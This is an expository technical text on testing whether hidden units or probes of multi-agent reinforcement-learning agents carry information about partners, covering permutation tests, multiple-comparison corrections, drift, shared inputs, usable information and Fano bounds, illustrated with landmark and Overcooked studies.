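Even a hidden unit with no link to the other agent will usually score above zero, so a researcher needs to know what scores to expect by chance. These can be estimated from surrogate data, most simply made by shuffling the target values across trials.

A permutation test repeats the shuffle $B$ times and compares the real score $\hat I$ with the shuffled scores $\hat I_b$:

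$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \hat I_b \ge \hat I\}}{B+1}$$

The p-value is small when few shuffled scores equal or exceed the real one. With 200 shuffles and the usual threshold of 0.05, a unit passes if at most nine do so. An unrelated unit therefore passes about 4.98% of the time (10/201). Binning bias has little effect on this test because it raises the real and shuffled scores about equally.

### Testing hundreds of units at once

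If a researcher tests 500 units against four target variables at the 5% significance level, about 100 of the 2,000 tests will come out positive even if no unit encodes anything about the other agent. Repeating the tests at ten time lags raises that number to about 1,000.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment that demonstrated this problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Some components of its activations still had a statistically significant correlation with whether a film review was positive.

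The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. For 2,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.000025. A permutation test with $B$ shuffles can't return a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so reaching that threshold takes about 40,000 shuffles.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass, if the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and keeps the first $k$ results. The procedure also needs enough shuffles. With 2,000 tests and 200 shuffles, nothing passes unless at least 200 tests reach the smallest possible p-value.

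A third method needs fewer shuffles. For each shuffle of the target, the researcher scores every unit and records only the highest score. A unit passes if its real score is higher than 95% of these maxima. Since the same shuffle applies to all units, the method also accounts for units that carry overlapping information. With four target variables, the researcher can run the method separately for each, using an error rate of 1.25% instead of 5%.

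These corrections don't show that training put the information there. In the random BERT model, a probe predicted whether a review was positive with better than trivial accuracy, because even random weights pass on some information about the words. A random network that sees the other agent move will also contain some information about its goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. This shows how much information a unit would have about the target without training, whereas shuffled labels only show whether it has any.

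### Shuffling whole episodes

A permutation test is exact if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution. Otherwise, according to *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020), its error rate can be far from 5%, even with unlimited data. Time steps in recordings of agents are often not independent, because successive ones resemble each other.

Suppose a researcher records 100 episodes of 50 time steps each. The other agent's goal, left or right, stays fixed throughout an episode. A hidden unit stores which half of the room the observing agent started in, which is unrelated to the goal. The 5,000 time steps contain only 100 independent combinations of goal and starting position, and chance imbalances among them give the unit an average score of about 0.007 bits. If the researcher shuffles individual time steps, only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed 0.0006 bits,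 so the unit passes the test roughly 80% of the time.

The solution is to shuffle goals between whole episodes. *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (Harris, 2021) describes the same idea for recordings from repeated experiments. Two linked signals should match better when they come from the same run than from different runs. This comparison requires no assumption about how the signals change within a run, but it needs several independent runs.

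A researcher with only one long run can instead shift one signal in time relative to the other. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) compares the real alignment with every shift from $-N$ to $N$ steps. Shifting preserves the order within each signal, but the test requires at least one signal to be stationary, meaning its statistical properties don't change over time.

### Agents that never met

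Shuffling whole episodes isn't enough if the episodes change as the agents learn. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) points out that a trial shuffle tests both whether two signals are independent and whether all trials come from the same distribution. The p-value can therefore be small even when the signals are independent, because the distribution changed across trials.

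Suppose two agents train in separate rooms. Each cooperates on half of the rounds in the first half of training and on 10% of the rounds in the second half. Their actions are independent within each half, but over the whole of training they have about 0.025 bits of mutual information, because an agent that cooperates is probably in the first half, when the other also cooperates more. With 12,000 rounds, only 5% of shuffled scores would exceed about 0.0002 bits.

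Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this produces false positives. They used transfer entropy, the measure that Sangati and Hofmann applied to evolved agents. With $Y_t$ and $X_t$ as the two agents' current actions and $X_{t+1}$ as the second agent's next one, it is

$$T_{Y\to X} = I(X_{t+1};Y_t|X_t)$$

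The main experiments used two games. In one, a social dilemma, agents repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a public good and see only how many agents contributed in the last round. In the other, a coordination game, agents move along a corridor, and the payoff depends on how many arrive together. The agents learn the value of each action from experience. They explore at random at first, and the exploration rate falls to 2% by round 7,823 of 12,000.

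The researchers paired agents from separate runs, so neither could have influenced the other. Each of 100 random seeds provided six independent runs and 20 ordered pairs of agents, for 2,000 pairs per game. They tested each pair by shuffling one agent's actions 200 times. A sound test should flag about 5% of these pairs as linked, but this one flagged 100% in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the coordination game.

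Discarding low scores would not have cleanly separated the false links from the genuine ones. In the social dilemma, the false links had a median score of about 0.012 bits, which is within the range of scores for genuine links between agents that did interact. A cutoff high enough to remove every false link would also have removed 21.7% of the genuine ones.

Declining exploration was a major cause. The test still flagged every pair when the researchers gave each agent its own rate of decline, so the agents didn't have to change in step. When they kept exploration constant, the test flagged 23.5% of pairs, which they attribute to learning changing the agents' behaviour. They also replaced the agents with simulated coin tosses. The test flagged all 2,000 pairs when the probability of heads fell over time, but only 5.8% when it stayed constant at the same average.

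### Shuffling inside blocks of training time

One remedy is to discard the first 8,000 rounds, when exploration is still changing. Another is to keep all the data and shuffle only within short blocks of training time. In the two-room example, if we shuffle within each half, both agents still cooperate more in the first half. The surrogate data then also have about 0.025 bits of mutual information, so the real score is no longer unusually high. A third remedy is to shuffle within blocks and also condition the score on the block.

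Papadopoulos and Psannis compared the three, using 32 blocks of 375 rounds:

| False-positive rate | Social dilemma, one learner | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Shuffle within blocks and condition on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

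Shuffling within blocks brings the false-positive rate close to 5% in both games as the researchers first set them up. But with four learners in the social dilemma instead of one, every remedy flags too many pairs, and the researchers did not identify the cause. After round 8,000, a standard test found 95.7% of the action series stationary with one learner, but only 43.7% with four. The figure for the coordination game was 56.8%, yet discarding early rounds left more false positives there than in the four-learner dilemma. The stationarity test therefore doesn't reliably show which setting will have more false positives.

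Shifting one series in time did not help. With the early rounds included, it still flagged 100% of pairs in the social dilemma and 98.2% in the coordination game. Like a full shuffle, a shift compares early behaviour with late behaviour and so destroys the pattern the two series share. Eight blocks gave a false-positive rate of 16.5% in a smaller test, while 16 to 256 blocks gave rates near or below 5%.

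A test that rarely finds anything will also have few false positives, so the researchers added real links of known strength to see whether each remedy could detect them. They did this by making one agent copy the other's previous action on a chosen share of rounds. With copying on 4% of rounds in the social dilemma, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, conditioning on the block detected 58%, and discarding the early rounds detected 48.5%. At half that strength, about 0.0004 bits, each remedy detected fewer than half of the links. The uncorrected test reported a link every time, whether or not there was one.

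Shuffling within blocks can produce false positives when behaviour changes quickly within a block, because the shuffle destroys that change too. In simulated series of this kind, the false-positive rate rose to 31.75%. The method can also miss slow influences, because they survive the shuffle and appear in the surrogate data. In one test where the influencing agent's behaviour changed gradually over the whole run, shuffling within blocks detected 43% of the real links, compared with 58% for discarding the early rounds.

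### What this means for scores of hidden units

The study scored actions, not hidden units, but the drift problem also affects ordinary mutual information. When Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the social dilemma test with it, the full series gave false positives for all 400 pairs, and discarding the early rounds reduced the rate to 2.2%. The problem also occurs when actions are continuous rather than yes-or-no. In a version with continuous actions and a nearest-neighbour estimator, the test flagged 39 of 40 unrelated pairs. Papadopoulos and Psannis report block shuffling only for transfer entropy, but the two-room example suggests it should work for mutual information as well.

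Drift can easily create a false link when a researcher records hidden units during training. The observing agent's activations change as it learns, and the other agent's skill rises over the same period, so a unit that merely drifts upwards will have mutual information with that skill. Shuffling within blocks is a poor solution here, because skill also changes slowly and a unit that really encodes it could fail the test. It seems better to freeze the observing network and record it against partners of different skill in random order.

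Drift produces false positives only when both variables change over time, so randomizing the order helps. If the researcher draws a new random goal for the other agent in every episode, drift in the unit alone doesn't cause false positives, and shuffling goals between episodes gives an exact test. Drift within an episode can still matter if the goal also changes during it. For example, a unit that counts time steps would have information about any goal that tends to change late in an episode. Comparing the same time step across episodes avoids this problem.

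### One run's score describes that run

A statistically sound score from one network may not generalise to others. Papadopoulos and Psannis also measured the mutual information between what a learning agent observed and what it did next in the social dilemma. Across 100 runs that differed only in their random seed, the score averaged 0.62 bits but ranged from 0 to 0.918. It was above 0.6 bits in 66 runs and below 0.3 in 16. From a single run, a researcher could therefore have concluded that this learning algorithm makes agents respond strongly to others, or that it makes them ignore others.

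Even an agent with a fixed rule, copying the majority's action from the previous round, scored anywhere from 0.004 to 1 bit. The score depends on how much the majority's behaviour varies, which depends on the other agents. In the same comparison, evolved agents scored almost zero because they contributed in only 0.3% of rounds. Their actions had 0.03 bits of entropy, so their mutual information with anything could not exceed 0.03 bits.

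Showing that a training method produces hidden units that encode a partner's goal requires several training runs, because more episodes from one network only make the estimate for that network more precise.

### Agents that respond to the same signal

Like drift, an input that several agents receive at the same time is a common cause. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten language-model agents that each guessed a number, trying to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses, but they all received the same feedback, "too high" or "too low", so their guesses could move together without any agent modelling the others.

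Riedl used two kinds of surrogate data. One swaps guesses between agents within a round, which tests whether it matters who made each guess. The other shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves individual behaviour but breaks the alignment between agents. Guesses are likely to change systematically as a group approaches its target, so the time shift has the weakness described above. Riedl also repeated the analysis after removing the trend over time and compared it with data shuffled in short blocks. These tests concern the agents' guesses, so they don't show whether any network encodes another agent.

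### Comparing the hidden units of two agents

In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey score a hidden unit in one agent's network against a hidden unit in another agent's network, rather than against the other agent's goal. They call a set of agents with high scores among themselves a coalition.

Their first experiment has 12 agents in three groups of four, and each group contains two pairs. Each agent has 32 hidden units and receives its own identity, a target shared by its group and a target shared by its pair in every episode. It chooses one of four actions and gets a higher reward if its choice matches those of its group and its partner. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded the hidden units over 150 episodes and sorted the activations into eight bins. For each pair of agents, they randomly sampled eight units from each network and averaged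 the mutual information over all 64 combinations.

The averages form a graph in which agents are nodes and scores are the weights of the links. To divide the agents into sets $A$ and $B$, the method looks for a low value of

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

where $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between the sets and $\text{vol}(A)$ adds up the link weights of every agent in $A$. Dividing by the volumes discourages splits that isolate a single weakly connected agent. The method finds an approximate solution from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the scores, and puts agents with positive and negative entries on opposite sides. It can then divide each side again.

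In four of five runs, the first split kept every group intact. The second level recovered all six pairs in every run. The researchers then had two agents swap groups partway through training. Each agent's scores with its new group rose above those with its old one, and the graph showed the new groups in all five runs. Rewards dipped after the swap but had recovered by then, so they no longer showed the change.

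### Shared inputs explain these groups

In the experiment by Berg and colleagues, the agents never observe each other and have no memory. During the recording, an agent's hidden activations depend only on its fixed identity and the two targets it receives. By the data processing inequality, two agents' hidden units can share no more information than the agents' inputs do. If the four possible values of each target are equally likely, the limit is 4 bits for partners, 2 bits for other members of the same group, and zero for agents in different groups. The graph therefore recovers how the experimenters distributed the targets, although Berg and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of informational coupling between agents.

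The swap has the same explanation. If the two agents had kept receiving their old groups' targets, their hidden units would have remained independent of those in their new groups, so only the change in inputs could have changed the scores. Untrained networks with random weights also respond to their inputs, so they would probably show similar groups. Comparing the trained agents with them would reveal how much training contributed.

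The researchers ran a control for shared inputs. They separately trained 12 agents, each to imitate one of three fixed rules, and agents with the same rule chose the same action 98.4% of the time. They gave every agent its own random inputs and recorded the hidden units. The average score within groups was 1.01 times the average between groups, so the graph showed no meaningful groups. When all agents received the same inputs, false groups appeared.

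Berg and colleagues take the ratio of 1.01 as evidence that their method detects real coupling and not just similar behaviour. However, independent inputs guarantee independent hidden states in networks like these, however the agents were trained. All the true scores are then zero, and the ratio compares only bias and noise. The agents from the main experiment would also show no groups under these conditions:

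| | Inputs shared within groups or by all | Independent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rewarded for matching their group | Groups appear | No groups possible |
| Agents trained separately | Groups appear | No groups (ratio 1.01) |

The result depends on the inputs in both rows, so the control shows that shared inputs can create false groups, but it doesn't show that the groups in the main experiment are real coalitions. The scores can still show which agents respond to the same information, which may help with monitoring when the inputs are unknown. The paper acknowledges that mutual information can't distinguish direct interaction from shared inputs, and suggests using the method to screen for cases that need closer study.

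Averaging over randomly chosen units also shows only that two agents' networks are related, not which units are responsible. Suppose only one of the 32 units in each network carried the link, and these two units shared 1 bit. A random sample of eight units from each network would include both only one time in 16, and when it did, the average over the 64 pairs of units would be 1/64 of a bit. Even a high average would not show what the shared information is about, because the calculation has no target variable such as a goal or belief.

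### Word positions in place of agents

Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a single language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model read short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. The researchers recorded its activations in a middle layer at each name and treated these four positions as the agents. Each condition had 200 texts, repeated for five random seeds, and the researchers varied which name had which role and which team came first.

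When the texts described two teams, the graph separated them for all five seeds. When the texts described a single team, the same split appeared for only one seed. The method also recovered teams from descriptions of who worked with whom, without any team labels. When labels and interactions conflicted, the recovered groups matched the labels.

The effects were consistent but small. In the two-team texts, scores within teams were about 9% higher than scores between teams. Some mutual information between the four positions is expected, because one network reads the whole text and activations at later positions can draw on earlier ones. Teammates' names also tend to appear close together, as in "Alice and Bob", which could explain part of the grouping. The researchers randomised the order of the teams, but this doesn't separate teammates. At most, the result shows that the model's activations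 reflect the relationships in a text. The paper also cautions that the test doesn't show coalitions of agents inside a language model.

### Controls for agents that do interact

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two interacting mice at the same time and found that activity in the two brains was correlated. The correlation fell when a divider separated the mice, and it was not above chance for mice from different pairs that had never interacted directly. The correlation between interacting mice remained after the researchers removed each signal's dependence on its own past.

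These controls rule out several explanations based on the recording conditions. They don't fully rule out shared inputs, because two mice in the same encounter hear the same sounds and take part in the same fights. The divider changes those experiences as well as the contact between the animals. The researchers also found that shared activity emerged between artificial agents as they began to interact socially. The researchers' method identifies directions in which the activity of two networks varies together, so it can miss the nonlinear relationships that mutual information would find.

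A researcher who has recorded the shared input can remove its effect before comparing the two networks. Harris subtracts whatever a linear combination of the shared signals could predict, then checks whether signals from the same run still match better than signals from different runs. When comparing two runs, the researcher has to remove the shared signals of both, because removing only one run's signals can create a false correlation. However, hidden units often respond nonlinearly to their inputs, and these responses can remain after the subtraction and look like a link between the agents.

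A randomised private variable avoids this difficulty. In each episode, the researcher gives the other agent a randomly chosen piece of information, like the private bits in Arnold and colleagues' task, and scores the observing agent's hidden units against it. If the shared inputs don't contain that information, they can't explain a reliable score. The observing agent must have learned it from the other agent's behaviour, unless the experiment leaks it some other way. In the 12-agent experiment, the true score would be zero, because no agent could observe another.

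## What do trained agents' hidden layers reveal about their partners?

Researchers who study trained game-playing agents often train a probe to predict the partner's goal or skill from a whole hidden layer, instead of scoring each unit. The probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the layer and that goal or skill, but it doesn't show which units hold the information.

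### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. The reward is higher when every landmark has an agent close to it, and lower when agents collide. Nothing assigns agents to landmarks, so each agent has to pick one that the others will leave free. Each agent observes 14 numbers, which give its own position and velocity and where the landmarks and the other agents are relative to itself. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

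After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the networks and recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 time steps each. For every time step, they trained linear probes on one agent's observation, one of its hidden layers or its actions to predict the landmark where another agent would end the episode.

The first probes did unusually well because the agents had developed favourite landmarks. In one run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. A probe can predict that destination without using any information from the network. The researchers therefore switched to agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode, which makes it harder for the agents to rely on fixed habits.

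Favourite landmarks also let agents coordinate without tracking one another. Matiisen and colleagues tested this by pairing one trained agent with two partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks. With the agent that had a 99% preference for one landmark, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the partners left its favourite free, but in at most 5% when they left another one free.

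An extended version of the study, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), gives these results for the shuffled agents:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy for another agent's final landmark |
|---|---|
| Observation | close to 33% (chance) |
| Hidden layer 1 | 55–80%, depending on the time step |
| Hidden layer 2 | lower than layer 1 |
| Actions | close to 33% |

The 2018 version reported 50–70% for layer 1, using a single split into training and test episodes instead of four-fold cross-validation. In both versions, the probes beat chance at the first time step. The researchers suggest this is because agents tend to go to the nearest landmark. Accuracy increased over the episode but never reached 100%, perhaps because an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, not where each of the other agents is going.

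### Information that a linear probe can use

The probes predicted the partner's destination better from layer 1 than from the observation, even though the network computes layer 1 entirely from the observation. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information layer 1 can contain, because a linear probe can extract only the information that a weighted sum of its inputs captures. Which landmark is nearest to a partner depends on distances, and a weighted sum of coordinates can't calculate those.

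Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a given class of probes can extract. Let $f[u](t)$ be the probability that a probe $f$ gives to the true target value $t$ after reading the activations $u$. For a class of probes $\mathcal{V}$, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(U \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T|U), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T|U) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[u](t)\big]$$

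The average on the right is the probe's cross-entropy, which is low when the probe gives high probabilities to the true values. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T|U)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the class can reach, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest that a probe in the class can reach without reading the activations. If the class contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

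A simplified version of the landmark task shows how a hidden layer can increase usable information. Suppose there are two landmarks, one on each side of the room, and the partner always goes to the one on its own side. Let $a$ be +1 if the partner is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and define $b$ the same way for landmark 1's position. All four combinations are equally likely. The partner goes to landmark 1 when $a$ and $b$ agree and to landmark 2 when they differ, so the pair $(a, b)$ has 1 bit of mutual information with the destination.

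A linear probe can't use that bit. Whatever weights it gives $a$ and $b$, any improvement in one case makes another worse by at least as much. Its cross-entropy is therefore lowest when it ignores both and gives each landmark a probability of one half, which means the usable information is zero.

Suppose a hidden layer has one unit with activation $\max(0, a+b)$ and another with activation $\max(0, -a-b)$. The two activations add up to 2 when $a$ and $b$ agree and to 0 when they differ, so a linear probe can identify the destination. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

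Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. For a reader who can't decrypt them, the messages hold almost no usable information about the opponent's plans. Decrypting them creates usable information without adding any mutual information.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently simple class of probes, the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, even for high-dimensional activations. However, the result applies only to that class, so "the layer has 0.5 bits of usable information about the partner's goal" means little unless the researcher also states which probes could use it.

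So for the landmark agents, layer 1 makes the partner's destination more explicit than the observation does. Training may not explain all of this difference, because a layer of 128 random nonlinear units would probably also help a linear probe. The researchers compared layer 1 with the observation, the actions and random noise. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the difference comes from training.

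### From accuracy to bits

A probe's cross-entropy also gives a lower bound on mutual information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive it by splitting the cross-entropy $H_q(T|U)$ of a probe $q$ into two parts:

$$H_q(T|U) = H(T|U) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after reading the activations perfectly. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the correct ones $p$ and is never negative. A probe's cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, so

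$$I(T;U) \ge H(T) - H_q(T|U)$$

The cross-entropy has to come from fresh episodes, because a probe can memorise the ones it trained on.

When a paper reports only accuracy, Fano's inequality gives a similar bound. Robert Fano derived it in the early 1950s, and Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as arguably still the most versatile tool of its kind. If the target has $K$ possible values and the probe is wrong with probability $e$, then

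$$H(T|U) \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

To see why, suppose someone knows the probe's answer and wants the true value. They first need to learn whether the probe is right, which takes $h(e)$ bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $e$, they also need to learn which of the other $K-1$ values is correct, and this takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits.

Three equally likely landmarks have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so probe accuracy translates into bits as follows:

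| Probe accuracy | Remaining uncertainty, at most | Mutual information, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| 55% | 1.44 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 80% | 0.92 bits | 0.66 bits |

Layer 1 of the landmark agents therefore holds at least 0.14 bits of information about a partner's destination when the probe is least accurate, and at least 0.66 bits when it is most accurate. The observation must hold at least as much, by the data processing inequality, even though a linear probe recovers almost none of it. These figures are approximate because the shuffled agents still had slight preferences for some landmarks.

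A low bound doesn't show that there is little information, because overconfidence can lower a probe's bound even when its accuracy shows that the information is there. Suppose a probe picks the right landmark 80% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99.9% and splits the rest equally between the other two. Its cross-entropy is about 2.19 bits, which exceeds the target's entropy, so the bound is negative and therefore useless. If the same probe gave its choice a probability of 80%, the bound would be 0.66 bits.

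### The observing agent's own destination

The observing agent's own goal could also explain the landmark result. Probes predicted that agent's own destination more accurately than its partners' destinations. If the three agents always ended at different landmarks, a probe that used only the observing agent's destination would predict a partner's correctly 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 55% would be only slightly better.

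Knowing the agent's own destination still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the partner's destination. By Fano's inequality with two possible values, an accuracy of 80% implies that layer 1 provides at least $1 - h(0.2) = 0.28$ bits about the partner's destination beyond what the agent's own destination provides. An accuracy of 55% guarantees only 0.007 bits. The agent's own destination therefore can't explain the best results, but it could explain nearly all of the weakest ones.

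The actual shuffled teams covered all three landmarks in only 43% of episodes, so an agent's own destination was probably a weaker clue than in the calculation. A direct test would use the conditional form of usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information that probes can use beyond what another variable provides. One probe would receive only the agent's own destination, and a second would also receive the activations. The difference between their cross-entropies would measure how much usable information the activations add.

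### When the probe learns the task itself

A more powerful probe would give a higher accuracy and a tighter bound, but it might compute something that the network never did. In the landmark task, a probe with its own hidden layers could calculate distances and predict the partner's destination directly from the observation. Its accuracy on layer 1 would then be poor evidence that the agent used its partner's position at all.

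Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

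| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the large nonlinear one could also memorise most of the random tags, so its accuracy on parts of speech is less informative about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

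Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. For estimating mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They see no difference between learning the task and finding the information, since a probe can learn the task only if its input contains the information.

But their argument implies, as they point out, that the activations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because BERT almost certainly gives different activations for every sentence. They suggest comparing the activations with a simpler baseline, such as the identity of the word. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than the baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was at most 12% higher.

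The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The best available probe estimates how much information a layer contains, and in a network without memory the input always contains at least as much. A restricted probe measures how much of that information the network has made accessible, which is more relevant to how an agent processes what it sees of its partner. Xu and colleagues' definition makes that restriction explicit.

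Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% accuracy on a random-tag task for a probe that had been more selective than its rivals in other tests. Control tasks rely on the assumption that a probe can predict random labels only by learning them itself. If the activations already make each word easy to recognise, they account for some of the probe's success.

When probing agents, the control task should test the most likely alternative explanation for a probe's score, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. To test this, one of the controls shuffles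 the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same approach would work for the landmark agents. A researcher could shuffle the partners' destinations only among episodes in which the observing agent ended at the same landmark. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn whatever the agent's own destination reveals about its partners' destinations, so any advantage on the real labels would have to come from something else.

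### Partners with different skills in Overcooked

Unlike its position, a partner's skill can't be observed at a glance. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) studies skill in a version of the cooperative game Overcooked where two players make soup in a small kitchen. The observing agent has a recurrent network with 128 hidden units. It is rewarded only for making and delivering soup, so it is never directly trained to predict its partner.

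The partner can either put ingredients in the pot or serve the finished soup. It has a separate speed for each job, which the researchers set by choosing how many time steps it waits between actions. The observing agent can't see these speeds, but it has an extra action that tells its partner which job to do. To use that action well, it has to find out which job each new partner does faster.

This pressure depended on the observing agent's own speed. When the researchers made the agent faster, it tended to learn a strategy that ignored its partner's abilities, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn a good strategy.

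The researchers compared networks trained under three conditions:

- The full condition had partners of varied speeds, and the agent could direct them.
- The single-partner condition had only one partner throughout training.
- The no-influence condition had varied partners, but the agent couldn't direct them.

They then recorded each network with 46 different partners in five kitchens, for 20 episodes per combination. For various times $t$, they averaged the hidden activations from the start of the episode to $t$ and trained a linear probe on the average to predict the partner's speed at one of the jobs.

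At the start of an episode, the probes were no more accurate than a probe trained on random numbers. As the agent gained experience with its partner, accuracy rose in all three conditions. It was highest in the full condition and lowest in the no-influence condition, where it was even lower than for networks trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents come to represent their partners' abilities when they can influence what their partners do.

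The agent's behaviour fits this conclusion. In the full condition, partners spent more time on the job they were faster at. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered, the agent gave the new partner a different job, and the hidden activations, plotted in two dimensions, shifted towards the region typical of partners with those strengths.

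The influence condition may have changed the evidence available to the agent as well as the pressure to use it. An agent that can assign jobs can try its partner at both and see how fast it does each. Without that control, the partner changed jobs on a schedule, so the agent may have had less opportunity to learn about one of the speeds. By the data processing inequality, less evidence lowers the maximum amount of information the hidden units can hold about the speeds. Running all the networks on the same recorded episodes would separate the two explanations. The possibility that the agent influences the speeds is less of a concern here, because they are fixed before the episode begins.

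The single-partner result also suggests that some of the information is a by-product of memory. A fast partner fills the pot sooner, so a recurrent network that keeps any record of the kitchen will be in a different state. The probe trained on random numbers can't show how large this effect is, so an untrained recurrent network would be a better baseline.

The probes also had an easier test than the agents. The researchers evaluated the agents with new partners, but they trained and tested the probes on the same partners. For each combination of speeds, they put 16 episodes in the training set and four in the test set. A probe could therefore learn to recognise 46 particular partners without learning a general scale of speed. Holding out whole partners would test for this, as would a control task that gives each partner a random speed label.

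The result is also hard to express in bits, because the researchers scored the probes with a "distance-aware" accuracy, which suggests partial credit for near misses, and Fano's inequality uses the plain error rate. The probes read the whole hidden layer, so they don't show which of the 128 units encode speed. The researchers didn't change any activations to see whether behaviour would change. For each kitchen, they trained five networks and analysed the one that earned the most reward, so the results may not describe a typical network.

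### Agents that can't see their partners

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which observed only their own position, orientation and what they were holding. Their partners ranged from reliable to almost entirely random. The blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

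The researchers interpret this as partner modelling without sight. This is possible in principle, because an agent that finds no ingredients have arrived in the pot has evidence about its partner even though it can't see the partner. But the soup counts measure performance, not information, and training with unreliable partners could also teach an agent a cautious strategy that works reasonably well with anyone. Telling these explanations apart would require probing the blind agents' hidden units for the partner's reliability.

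### Recognising an opponent

Competitive games can produce similar results. *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (Ostrow, 2022) describes a recurrent network trained against opponents that followed various fixed strategies. A linear classifier identified the current opponent from the network's activity with 96% accuracy, although the network had no special component for modelling opponents. The network also adapted to strategies it had not faced before. Moving its activity towards the pattern for a different opponent reduced its reward almost to the level of random play.

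An accuracy of 96% is hard to interpret without knowing the number of opponents. With two equally likely opponents, it implies at least 0.76 bits of mutual information, while with ten it implies at least 2.95 bits. A probe may also recognise an opponent from any distinctive habit, even one that has no bearing on how to play against it.

### Agents trained to encode others

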